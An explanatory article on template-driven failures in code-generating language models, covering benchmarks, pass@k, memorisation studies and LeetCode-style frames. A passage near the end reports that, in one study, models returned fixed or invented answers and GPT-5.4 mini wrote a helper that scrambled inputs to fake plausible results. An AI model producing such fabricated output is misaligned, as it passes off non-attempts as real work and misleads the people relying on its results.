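# Template-driven failures in code-generating language models

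## What counts as a template, and how generated code is tested

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, such as the description of a programming task or the top of an unfinished file, and continues it with program code. Programmers use these models in code editors, in chat assistants and in agents that edit whole projects. Much of the output follows outer forms that human programmers repeat from one program to the next. In a template-driven failure, the program has the right outer form, including the class, function name and indentation, but lacks the logic that the task requires or contains logic for some other task.

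A template here is a recurring outer form of code that fits many tasks. It may be a class name, a signature (a function's name, parameters and return type), the block of lines that reads a contest program's input, or the standard outline of a known algorithm. Boilerplate is a narrower term for code that programmers repeat almost unchanged across many programs and that contains little task-specific logic, such as a series of import lines.

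Most use of templates is harmless. Correct programs share library calls, boilerplate and stock algorithms, so *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not count similarity to existing code as a fault in itself. Repeating familiar code that is correct for the task is benign reuse. The paper defines harmful memorisation as solving a task and then failing a changed version of it with code that still resembles the original solution. A model can show this behaviour whether or not the task was in its training data.

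### Writing code one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word, a symbol or a stretch of spaces. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. Ordinary decoding never goes back to change a token, so an early choice, such as `return` where the task needed `for`, affects the rest of the function.

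Training teaches the model to assign high probability to whichever token came next in its training text. If thousands of files continue an opening the same way, that continuation gets nearly all the probability. The training text has fewer examples of the token that depends on a particular task's requirements.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, used this difference to sort tokens. They took a small sample of training examples, shuffled the answers so that each question had the wrong one, and trained a model on the result. The model could still predict boilerplate tokens, which fit any question, but not task-specific ones. When they then gave task-specific tokens more weight in ordinary training, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3, which suggests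 that the method captures a real distinction. Their data were records of models using software tools, so applying the finding to program code is an inference.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English for *n*-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured a 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It was 1.61 on 40 code samples and 4.73 on English descriptions of the same code. Within code, the hardest token to predict tends to be the first one in a new block, where the model has to choose the next control structure. Syntax then narrows the options for the tokens that follow.

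He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, looked at where programs go wrong. They compared failing answers from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model with correct solutions and marked the earliest point in each where the structure diverged, 46 points in all. At every step they computed the entropy of the model's next-token distribution,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Median entropy was 1.26 at the points of divergence and 0.03 at the other 2,889 steps, and 87% of the divergences fell at the start of a line. Often the correct token was in second or third place.

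A model's uncertainty often doesn't reveal that it has used the wrong template. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared whole passing and failing programs and found that their entropy distributions overlapped heavily, with many failing programs staying in low-entropy regions throughout. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) scored programs by their five most uncertain tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, a correct program looked more certain than an incorrect one 81% of the time on introductory contest problems, but only 57% of the time on short Python exercises. Guessing would give 50%. All of these measurements require access to the model's probabilities, so they come from open models, all of modest size.

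The task-specific part of a function can be as small as one token, as an older example shows. In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) gave the line `def multiply(x, y):` to a 1.3-billion-parameter completion model named Clippy. Clippy continued with `return x + y`. It then set `x` and `y` to `multiply1` and `multiply2`, which the program had never defined, added a line to print `x` and `y`, and began an English sentence about wanting a sum. The function is valid Python, but its `+` should be `*`. Rabin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned the common patterns around such prompts without the understanding needed to complete them. That is plausible, but this is one output from one small model, and they did not trace it to any training file, so the example is mainly of historical interest.

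### The LeetCode format

The best-known template in this field comes from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise algorithm problems, often before job interviews. At the end of March 2025 the site had about 3,505 problems, 3,115 of which accepted Python, by the count of Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*. A problem has a written statement with examples and limits on the input, followed by starter code. One problem that they reproduce gives a list of evenly spaced numbers with one value removed and asks for the missing value. Its starter code is:

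```python
class Solution:
    def missingNumber(self, arr: List[int]) -> int:
```

The user writes the body of the method. The solution class only gives the site's grading program a fixed place to find that method. LeetCode's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to reset any global variables in the first line of "your called method", which shows that the site calls the method rather than running the user's code as a standalone script. For design problems, the site instead calls a list of named functions on a custom class, as LeetCode's *General Introduction* explains.

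LeetCode users can try their code on a visible test case, which they can edit. *Flows* (2023) notes that LeetCode does not publish the tests that decide whether a submission passes. But when a submission fails, the site shows the user the input and expected output of the first test it failed, so the hidden tests become known one at a time.

`class Solution` turns up often in public code because Python problems on LeetCode, apart from the design problems, open with that line, and many users publish their answers. Xia and colleagues took their reference solutions from public GitHub repositories. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024) took most of its solutions from one such repository and the rest from the most upvoted answers on LeetCode. Neither work reports how many public files contain the class or how many copies any model saw in training, so it is safe to call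 the class "very common", but these works don't give a precise frequency.

### The harness and pass@1

Researchers grade generated code by running it. Comparing its text with a reference solution is a poor substitute. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a standard measure of textual overlap. Template-driven failures would score well on such a measure, since most of their text would also appear in a correct answer.

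The harness is the program that grades the generated code. It extracts the code from the model's output, adds any imports the code needs, and loads it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage). It then calls the function by an expected name with each test input and compares the returned value with the expected one. Small choices in the harness can change scores. For example, Chen and colleagues stopped generation as soon as the model began a new top-level function or class. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) report 42.7% for a small model in one of their harnesses and 42.1% for the same model on the same tasks in another. The difference is a single task, but they still compare results only within one harness.

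The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes every test. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers often generate several solutions per task and average. Chen and colleagues give the general formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions passes. With n solutions generated and c of them correct, the estimate for a task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

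where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, so a task with four correct solutions out of ten contributes 0.4. Each solution counts as all or nothing: one that passes 17 tests out of 18 scores the same as one that passes none.

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones.
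- MBPP+ has 378 short Python tasks. It is a version of an older set, MBPP, with more tests.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 function-level tasks, harder than those in MBPP+.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from LeetCode and two other contest sites and records each one's release date, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, describe a version with 612 problems and more than 18 tests per problem on average.

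The dates guard against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Jain and colleagues found that several models scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after the models' release or training cutoff, which is consistent with contamination by the older problems.

The number of tests matters too. Clippy's function would pass a test suite containing only `multiply(2, 2)`, since both operations give 4. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because some wrong programs had been passing the original tests.

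### Completion prompts and chat prompts

A completion prompt gives the model the start of a file and lets it continue, as code editors do. HumanEval originally used this form. The model receives a function's signature and docstring (a description of the function in quotation marks) and writes what comes next. The prompt doesn't include a request for a working solution. As Zhang, Yu and Zhang point out, the same lines could just as well begin an exercise sheet that leaves the function body blank for a student to fill in.

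A chat prompt puts the request in the user-and-assistant format, and the model writes a whole answer. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) used chat prompts containing a LeetCode problem, its starter code and an instruction to return only executable code, then submitted the answers to LeetCode. The request is explicit in these prompts, but the starter code still sets the structure of the answer. Results do not necessarily carry over between completion and chat prompts. For example, the blank bodies that Zhang, Yu and Zhang study in completion disappeared when three chat-tuned models answered freely.

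### One task, four answers

The following example is invented, and no model produced its answers. The task is to return the largest sum of two neighbouring numbers in a list of at least two integers. The test harness calls a method named `maxNeighbourSum`.

```python
# A: the ordinary frame with a correct body
class Solution:
    def maxNeighbourSum(self, nums: List[int]) -> int:
        return max(a + b for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))

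# B: the frame with an empty body
class Solution:
    def maxNeighbourSum(self, nums: List[int]) -> int:
        pass

# C: a correct body under the wrong name
class Solution:
    def maxPairSum(self, nums: List[int]) -> int:
        return max(a + b for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))

# D: a correct solution to a more famous problem
class Solution:
    def maxNeighbourSum(self, nums: List[int]) -> int:
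        best = current = nums[0]
        for n in nums[1:]:
            current = max(n, current + n)
            best = max(best, current)
        return best
```

Answer D solves the "maximum subarray" problem, a staple of textbooks and interviews, which asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list, however long. With three tests, the harness gets these results:

| Answer | `[-5, 2, 3]`, expects 5 | `[1, 2, 3]`, expects 5 | `[4, -1, 2]`, expects 3 | Verdict |
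|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 5 | 5 | 3 | pass |
| B: empty body | `None` | `None` | `None` | fail |
| C: wrong name | error: no such method | error: no such method | error: no such method | fail |
| D: famous problem | 5 | 6 | 5 | fail |

Answers B, C and D all contribute zero to pass@1, but they fail for different reasons. The misnamed method solves the problem, and would pass in a harness that called whatever method it found. The empty body gives no evidence of whether the model could have solved the task. The subarray code is a competent program for the wrong task. It passes the first test, and would have counted as correct if that had been the only test.

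Recording the kind of error helps a little. The misnamed method causes a runtime error, while the empty body and the subarray code both count as wrong answers. But the category for an empty body depends on how the model left it empty. A stub is a body that runs but does no work. The stub `pass` returns `None`, which is a wrong answer, while `raise NotImplementedError` causes a runtime error, as the misnamed method does. A placeholder is a comment such as "Your code here" in place of code. It causes a syntax error if nothing follows it, because Python requires at least one statement in a function. Opening a body with either a stub or a placeholder is called deferral, and finding it requires looking at the code.

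Answer D is the hardest to diagnose. Running it on the tests for maximum subarray would show that it solves that problem, but a model might produce it by misreading "neighbouring" as easily as by falling back on a familiar solution. One answer to one task isn't enough to distinguish these causes, so researchers make a controlled change to the prompt or the task, called a perturbation, and check whether the model's code changes as it should.

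## AlphaCode and Codex: early tests for copied code

Two research groups tested whether code models were solving problems or repeating solutions from their training data, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, searched the training data for text that matched the generated programs and found that AlphaCode had copied boilerplate but no core logic. Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, removed requirements from the prompts and found that Codex usually met the missing requirements anyway. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use versions of both methods.

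### Searching the training data for matches

DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests. It trained the models first on 715 GB of public code from GitHub and then on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated many programs, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of those that passed. All the training data was older than the test problems. Li and colleagues found that copying complete solutions from the training data would not have solved any of the problems in their validation set.

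The model could still have copied large or critical parts of solutions to similar problems. To check, Li and colleagues took 100 correct AlphaCode solutions, 50 in C++ and 50 in Python, from 16 problems. For each one, they found the longest unbroken string of characters, ignoring whitespace, that also appeared in the training data. They did the same for human solutions as a comparison. Contestants reuse code too, so a long match is not suspicious in itself.

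The two sets of matches had similar lengths. AlphaCode's were slightly longer on average, but about 3% of human solutions shared a string of more than 600 characters with CodeContests, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the text that AlphaCode's solutions shared with the training data was boilerplate for reading and parsing input. One example is FastIO, a Python class for fast input and output that is 805 characters long and appears in 1.66% of all human Python solutions.

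A search for the single longest match could miss several shorter ones, so Li and colleagues also divided 50 generated solutions into pieces that appeared in the fine-tuning data. They removed the longest match from each solution, then the longest match in what remained, and so on until nothing was left. In the example they print, the longest piece has 183 characters and comes from a solution to a different graph problem. It reads the input and builds a list of each node's neighbours, after which the two programs do different things with the graph. The researchers found no evidence of copied core logic in any of the 50 solutions.

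This is good evidence that AlphaCode didn't solve new problems by copying long blocks from old solutions. It is weaker evidence about template-driven failures, because the comparison with human solutions used only correct programs. A program that copied its logic from the wrong problem would have failed the tests and been left out of the sample.

Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. They gave a 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode model a simplified problem about finding the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of 50,000 generated programs were correct. The figure fell to 0.1% when they changed "maximum" to "minimum" in the statement, and to 0.03% when they left the function of the two numbers unspecified. These figures evidently count solutions to the original problem, since the unspecified version has no correct answer. The model rarely produced the original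 solution when the prompt no longer called for it, at least on this one problem.

### Leaving requirements out

Karmakar and D'Ambros tested the larger of two available Codex models on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, another site where programmers practise. They used completion prompts, with each problem statement in a docstring, at temperature 0. They then submitted the code to HackerRank's own tests. With full statements, Codex solved 111 of the 115 problems on this first run. They went on to change the prompts in three ways:

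| Change to the prompt | Problems tested | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output formats removed | 100 | 84 |
| Everything after the first sentence removed | 88 | 33 |
| Goal changed | 20 | 3 |

For the first change, Karmakar and D'Ambros excluded nine problems that had no stated input and output formats and six that were simple enough to solve without them. For 84 of the remaining 100, Codex's program still read its input and printed its output exactly as HackerRank required, although the prompt no longer described the formats. They concluded that Codex was producing code it had seen before.

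Codex could also have guessed the formats. Practice sites reuse a few conventions, such as a count on one line and the numbers on the next, and a model that had learned them would often guess the format of a new problem correctly. Karmakar and D'Ambros had no comparison group of new problems to rule this out. The closest comparison comes from AlphaCode. When Li and colleagues removed the input and output specification from problems newer than the training data but kept the examples, the share that their 1-billion-parameter model solved fell from 13.8% to 4.8%. Codex's much smaller loss may therefore be partly due to familiarity with the problems. But the comparison is only suggestive, because contest problems are harder than HackerRank's Python exercises and AlphaCode had ten submissions per problem.

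Convention explains the second result less well. Karmakar and D'Ambros used the 88 problems whose first sentence did not state a goal. One such sentence describes only Dr. John Wesley's spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, as the full problem requires, and it passed every test. An average is a reasonable guess for a list of marks, but Karmakar and D'Ambros report that Codex's solutions in this experiment also included matching starter code and comments, which would be much harder to guess.

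The third change is closest to a template-driven failure. One problem asks for the sum of the elements of a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex still returned the sum, much as Clippy added the two arguments of `multiply`. Codex failed 17 of the 20 changed problems, often by solving the original one, but Karmakar and D'Ambros don't say how many of those failures did so.

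Their further trials point to a possible cause other than memorising a particular problem. One HumanEval problem needs the logical operation XOR. Codex solved it, but failed when the prompt asked for the related operations NAND or XNOR. HumanEval's problems were written by hand and are unlikely to have been in Codex's training data, so a more likely explanation is that XOR is more common in code generally. Codex also did well on variants of Fizz Buzz, even though it is a well-known interview exercise. The standard program checks numbers for divisibility by three and five, and Codex gave correct programs for almost every other pair of factors the researchers tried.

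Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, came across a related effect by accident. They were testing GitHub Copilot, an editor assistant that ran on a Codex model, on 300 popular LeetCode problems, and their scores differed from those of an earlier study. The earlier prompts had begun with a comment containing a link to the problem on LeetCode. When they added the link to their own prompts, Copilot's pass@1 rose in all six languages:

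| Language | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| JavaScript | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| C | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| C# | 44.3% | 50.3% |
| C++ | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Java | 46.3% | 51.0% |

Copilot could not open the link, and a web address adds little to a problem statement beyond the problem's title. Döderlein and colleagues concluded that the link could lead Copilot to recite existing solutions. That is plausible, but the link may also have made careful, complete code more likely in general by marking the file as a LeetCode solution. Testing a link to the wrong problem would have helped distinguish these explanations.

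They found further signs of recall in Codex. On LeetCode problems in Python, removing the description and leaving only the signature raised pass@1 from 30.3% to 41.0%, while replacing the function's name with random characters cut it to 16.3%. On the handwritten HumanEval problems, removing the description cut pass@1 from 22.4% to 7.7%. Codex could apparently identify many LeetCode problems from the function's name alone. In JavaScript, C# and C, however, it did worse without the description.

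### Why the two methods can disagree

The simplest reason is that the researchers used different kinds of problem. AlphaCode's test problems were newer than its training data, while the HackerRank problems were old and public. A model could have memorised thousands of old solutions and still have to write new code for a new problem, so both groups could be right about their own model.

The methods can also disagree about the same program. Take two invented snippets that do the same thing:

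```python
total = 0
for x in nums:
    total += x

s = 0
for value in a:
    s = s + value
```

The longest string the two snippets share, ignoring whitespace, is the five-character `=0for`. If a model had learned the first snippet and produced the second, a substring search would find almost no overlap.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They compared two versions of each model, one from before and one from after it trained on a particular set of functions. Both versions received a function's signature and some of the code above it, and wrote the body. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the two generated ones on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if three conditions held:

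- the later version's code behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs;
- its text was not close to the original's;
- the earlier version's code did not reach the same 80%.

Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version reproduced this logic in a completely different arrangement and matched 80% of the outputs, while the earlier version matched none. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because the shared text was boilerplate, documentation or only part of the function.

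The percentages apply to an unusual set of functions, which Meeus and colleagues chose for their distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. The later versions had also trained on other material, and some of their matches may reflect better programming ability. Even so, the results show that AlphaCode's programs could have contained recalled logic that the substring search missed. Newer text-based measures, such as the overlap of 12-token sequences that *E2E-SWE* (2026) used on frontier models, could also miss recalled logic.

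Changing the prompt has its own blind spots. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small changes that a person would ignore, in increasing strength, to prompts from 19 benchmarks for eight open code models. If *m*ₖ is the average quality of a model's answers at strength *k*, their sensitivity score is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = maxₖ (*m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₊₁).

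In theory, a memorised answer should fail once the prompt no longer matches the training text, so a high sensitivity score suggests memorisation. But as Djiré and colleagues note, a high score can also mean that the model never learned the skill well. Scores were unexpectedly low on Defects4J (program bugs) and CVEFixes (security flaws), two datasets that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising from this data rather than memorising it. Another possibility is that the models can recall memorised solutions from altered prompts, which would also produce low scores. Codex often gave the original solutions to HackerRank problems even when much of the prompt was missing.

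Combining the two kinds of evidence avoids some of these errors, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues do so in their index of harmful memorisation.

### Which kinds of code models memorise

Later studies support AlphaCode's finding that models repeat boilerplate more readily than logic. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, generated 20,000 outputs without a prompt from CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter Python model. They found more than 40,000 different passages of at least six lines that were identical to the training data. In a sample of 381 of these passages, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, but only 14 contained conditional statements. Passages that were more common in the training data also appeared more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Conditionals were more common when the model was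 prompted with the first line of a function, appearing in 33 of 381 memorised passages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses copies with small changes.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, also counted approximate copies. They fine-tuned six models on code from 25 new GitHub repositories, gave each model 50 tokens from a training file, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the file. A continuation counted as an approximate copy if it scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that accounts for syntax and data flow. The models memorised licences more than anything else, and import statements more than any other type of code. They also memorised control flow, such as `if` statements and loops, but mostly in approximate form, so a search for exact matches would make memorisation look more confined to boilerplate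 than it is. Frequent and simple snippets were the most likely to be memorised. The models went through this small dataset six times, so the ranking is more likely than the rates to hold for other models.

Boilerplate is also easier to predict when the whole file is new to the model. Minkov's *Data Hound*, a study from Delft University of Technology, examined the standard sequences of calls that programmers write to use eight Java libraries. The files came from a dataset that excludes files found in common training sets. Given all the preceding tokens in a method, the 3-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 predicted the next token correctly 80.1% of the time in methods with boilerplate and 67.9% of the time in files that used none of these libraries. The 135-million-parameter model SmolLM scored 67.0% and 53.0%. Part of the gap comes from the files themselves, because both models also predicted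 tokens in the other methods of the boilerplate files more accurately than in files without these libraries.

The advantage disappeared when the models had to write a whole method from its signature alone. Minkov suggests that a signature doesn't reveal which library the method will use, so the model has no cue for the boilerplate.

Minkov also gave three models 64 tokens from methods with boilerplate and checked whether they reproduced the next 16 exactly. SmolLM did so in 3.3% of cases, StarCoder2 in 10.8%, and the 4-billion-parameter Mellum in 23.9%. Minkov didn't compare these results with ordinary code, so they can't show that models memorise boilerplate more than other code. Some of the exact continuations may also have been easy to predict rather than copied. Minkov looked up 50 per model in an index of the main training dataset and found the complete text for only 28 from SmolLM,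 22 from StarCoder2 and 13 from Mellum. However, the index was out of date and Mellum had other, undisclosed training data, so some of the missing text may still have been in the models' training data.

Boilerplate also made the code after it harder to predict. StarCoder2 got 39.9% of tokens right in ordinary lines that followed boilerplate, compared with 44.4% in those that followed other code in the same files. The other two models showed the same pattern. Minkov attributes this to the models' tendency to keep predicting boilerplate after it has ended.

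## The LeetCode solution class and other fixed frames

Boilerplate can also make a program fail outright, even when the logic inside it is correct. The frame of a program is the part that connects its logic to whatever runs it: the class, the function's name and parameters, and the line that calls the function. Three faults can break this connection:

- The model adds a class or method name that nobody asked for, such as `class Solution` in answer to a request for a plain function.
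- The model declares a function wrongly where the harness requires a fixed declaration.
- The frame looks right, but its body is empty or nothing calls it.

### Solution classes that nobody asked for

No published study seems to have measured how often models write `class Solution` when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Studies that use LeetCode problems usually can't measure this, because their prompts supply the class. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems with two prompts. Both included the starter code and told the model to use its exact method signature. The prompts in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* also included the starter code. A solution class in these studies shows only that the model followed the prompt. To measure the habit, researchers would have to ask for a plain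 function and count how often models write the class anyway, both on LeetCode problems and on tasks that don't resemble them.

Models have opportunities to learn the habit. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a method that raises the probability of programs that do well on tests. The training problems included 2,641 from LeetCode, and an example program in the paper begins with `class Solution`. The class is appropriate there, and the researchers did not test whether the models carried it over to other tasks.

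The closest available counts are of programs missing parts that LeetCode doesn't require. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C++, C, Java and Rust for contest problems that require a complete program. In Java, 593 compile errors (16.4%) came from programs without a public class, which the contest setting required but LeetCode does not. Some of these programs may have contained a bare `class Solution`, but the study didn't record class names.

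Missing imports were more common. They made up 56.6% of compile errors in C++, 35.5% in C, 20.5% in Rust and 8.1% in Java. The models differed widely in C++:

| Model | C++ compile errors | Missing imports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 532 (93.2%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 347 | 198 (57.1%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1,019 | 571 (56.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 542 (55.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 1,331 (53.5%) |
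| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1,211 | 620 (51.2%) |
| gpt-oss 120B | 102 | 1 (1.0%) |

These are shares of errors, not of all programs. Qwen2.5 14B left out far more imports than Gemini, but it also made many more errors of other kinds. A language model assigned the labels. On a hand-labelled sample of compile errors, its labels fully matched the human ones 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the language.

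Nogueira and colleagues suggest that some models may omit imports because they trained on more LeetCode submissions, which often lack them. Their own example, a program by GPT-4.1 mini, doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has a `main` function and two import lines and lacks only a third, for a particular integer type. That looks more like an oversight than a misplaced LeetCode answer. Asking the models to reason step by step first also reduced the share of missing imports in C++ from 56.6% to 40.7%.

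### Wrong declarations

LeetCode fixes the function declaration, and a model that doesn't see it has to guess. Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, gave GPT-4o the descriptions of 202 LeetCode problems and submitted its C programs to the site. LeetCode accepted 87.6% of them. Of the 25 that failed, 12 had runtime errors, seven gave wrong answers, two ran out of time and four did not compile. All four compile errors occurred because the function had the wrong number of parameters.

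The language probably contributed to this. C arrays don't store their length, so LeetCode's C declarations contain extra length parameters that the problem description doesn't have to mention. None of the four problems was rated hard, and GPT-4o may well have been able to solve them.

Chong and colleagues say that supplying LeetCode's declaration in the prompt can prevent these errors. It very likely can, but they didn't rerun the four problems, so nobody knows whether the functions would have passed. If all four had, acceptance would have risen from 87.6% to 89.6%.

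Declaration errors may be more common in weaker models. Arefin (2026), in *Beyond Pass Rate*, tested nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 languages, and 63.25% of the failed submissions were compile errors. This figure includes every error that stops a program from compiling, such as syntax and type errors, so it isn't the rate of wrong declarations.

A harness can create the same problem by requiring an unusual function declaration. The tests in *Cogito, ergo sum* (2025) required every function for contest problems to take a string as its only parameter. The paper acknowledges that this instruction did not always work, so the scores could differ from the models' real performance.

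### The `solve()` experiment

Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) deliberately imposed a frame and measured its effect in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*. They used 40 introductory problems from Aizu Online Judge, a practice site that runs each submission as a complete program and checks its output. A submission that defines a correct function but never calls it therefore fails.

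The baseline prompt gave the problem statement as a docstring. The altered prompt put this docstring inside a function named `solve()`, which followed published advice on prompting Codex. Codex and CodeGen, an open 16-billion-parameter model, each wrote 100 Python programs per problem. The researchers then added a call to `solve()` wherever a program lacked one, and tested the programs again:

| Programs tested | Codex: correct | CodeGen: correct |
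|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 39.9% | 9.9% |
| `solve()` prompt | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| `solve()` prompt, missing calls added | 26.1% | 17.4% |

The last two rows describe the same programs, so 11.3% of Codex's programs contained a correct `solve()` that they never called. For CodeGen the share was 9.7%, more than the 7.7% of its programs that worked unmodified. The total number of programs without a call must have been higher, since some of the uncalled functions were also wrong, but Shirafuji and colleagues say only that there were many.

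Missing calls account for a little under half of Codex's drop in score. Even with the calls added, Codex scored 13.8 points below its baseline, so the frame had also changed what it wrote inside the function. Shirafuji and colleagues suggest that the prompt forced Codex to fit the whole solution into one function. The 256-token limit on generation may also have lowered the score by cutting off some programs, which grew from 19 to 49 lines on average.

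CodeGen, by contrast, scored higher with `solve()` and the added calls than with any other prompt format. Shirafuji and colleagues conclude that CodeGen was better at writing single functions than whole programs. The same frame therefore helped one model and harmed the other, at least when the missing calls were added.

Import lines had a similar effect. When the prompt included `import math`, Codex's score fell from 39.9% to 35.9% and CodeGen's from 9.9% to 3.0%. Adding imports to finished programs changed neither score, so the drops came from the code the models wrote after seeing the line. Shirafuji and colleagues did not test these frames on the two newer models in their study, InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

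### Correct frames with empty bodies

Early code models sometimes wrote nothing useful under a correct signature. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined 557 wrong HumanEval solutions from six models. StarCoder wrote `pass` as the body of a function that was supposed to test whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers, and CodeGen answered a task about sorting and renaming numbers with `return []`. Meaningless code, a category that also includes longer code unrelated to the task, made up 7% to 25% of the wrong solutions from the four smaller models, so the rate of empty bodies alone was lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced no meaningless code.

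Nogueira and colleagues have a category for functions with an empty body but don't report its rate, because their tables omit any error type that stays at or below 3% in every column. Empty bodies therefore made up at most 3% of compile errors and at most 3% of runtime errors in each language. Models may still have left more bodies empty than this suggests, because the study excluded wrong output, which includes programs that run, print nothing and fail their tests.

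*An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) reports a much higher rate. The study tested Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 992 problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that each have a single numerical answer. The models worked inside coding tools that let them read and edit files. Each answer had to be a Java method with a fixed signature that computed the result and returned it in a standard object.

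All 7,593 methods had the right signature, but 2,913 of them (38.4%) made no attempt to compute the answer:

| What the method did | Methods |
|---|---|
| Returned a fixed number | 1,280 |
| Never set an answer | 1,216 |
| Returned an invented value, with a comment admitting it | 317 |
| Returned a sentence instead of a number | 100 |

Only three of these methods contained a TODO, so a search for the usual placeholders would have missed nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a helper function that multiplied and scrambled the problem's number to produce a plausible-looking answer. It used the helper for 792 problems and got none of them right.

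The rate of non-attempts depended heavily on the frame. GPT-5.4 mini failed to attempt 87.0% of the problems when it had to put a hundred methods in one class, compared with 41.8% when each problem had its own class. All three models attempted more problems with separate classes, and the lowest rate of non-attempts was 4.7%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Cursor editor.

These empty bodies may not have hidden many correct solutions. GPT-5.4 mini made 128 real attempts with the shared class and 577 with separate classes, but it got 132 correct answers both times, including some that it had hard-coded. The extra attempts were evidently for problems it couldn't solve. The 38.4% is also a poor guide to how often these models leave bodies empty in ordinary use, because many of the problems are very hard and the prompt asked for hundreds of solutions and told the models not to check their code. Later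 experiments examine more directly why models write placeholders.

### The adapter test

An adapter is a few lines of code that connect a program to a harness without changing the program's logic. Shirafuji and colleagues used a simple one when they added the missing calls. The following procedure combines their method with checks on the code itself:

1. Parse the code. Python's `ast` module can list a program's parts without running it. If parsing fails, look at the model's raw output, because the harness may have extracted the code badly or the length limit may have cut it off.
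2. Compare the classes, functions and parameters with those the prompt required. If the prompt never specified a name, a mismatch is a fault in the test, not in the answer.
3. Check whether the result depends on the inputs. A body that returns the same value for very different inputs has probably not done the task. Adikari and Herath's program also traced each returned value back through the code to see whether it started as a fixed number. But a few tasks do have constant answers, and a scrambled input varies without being a real attempt.
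4. Run the same program through an adapter that supplies the expected name or the missing call.
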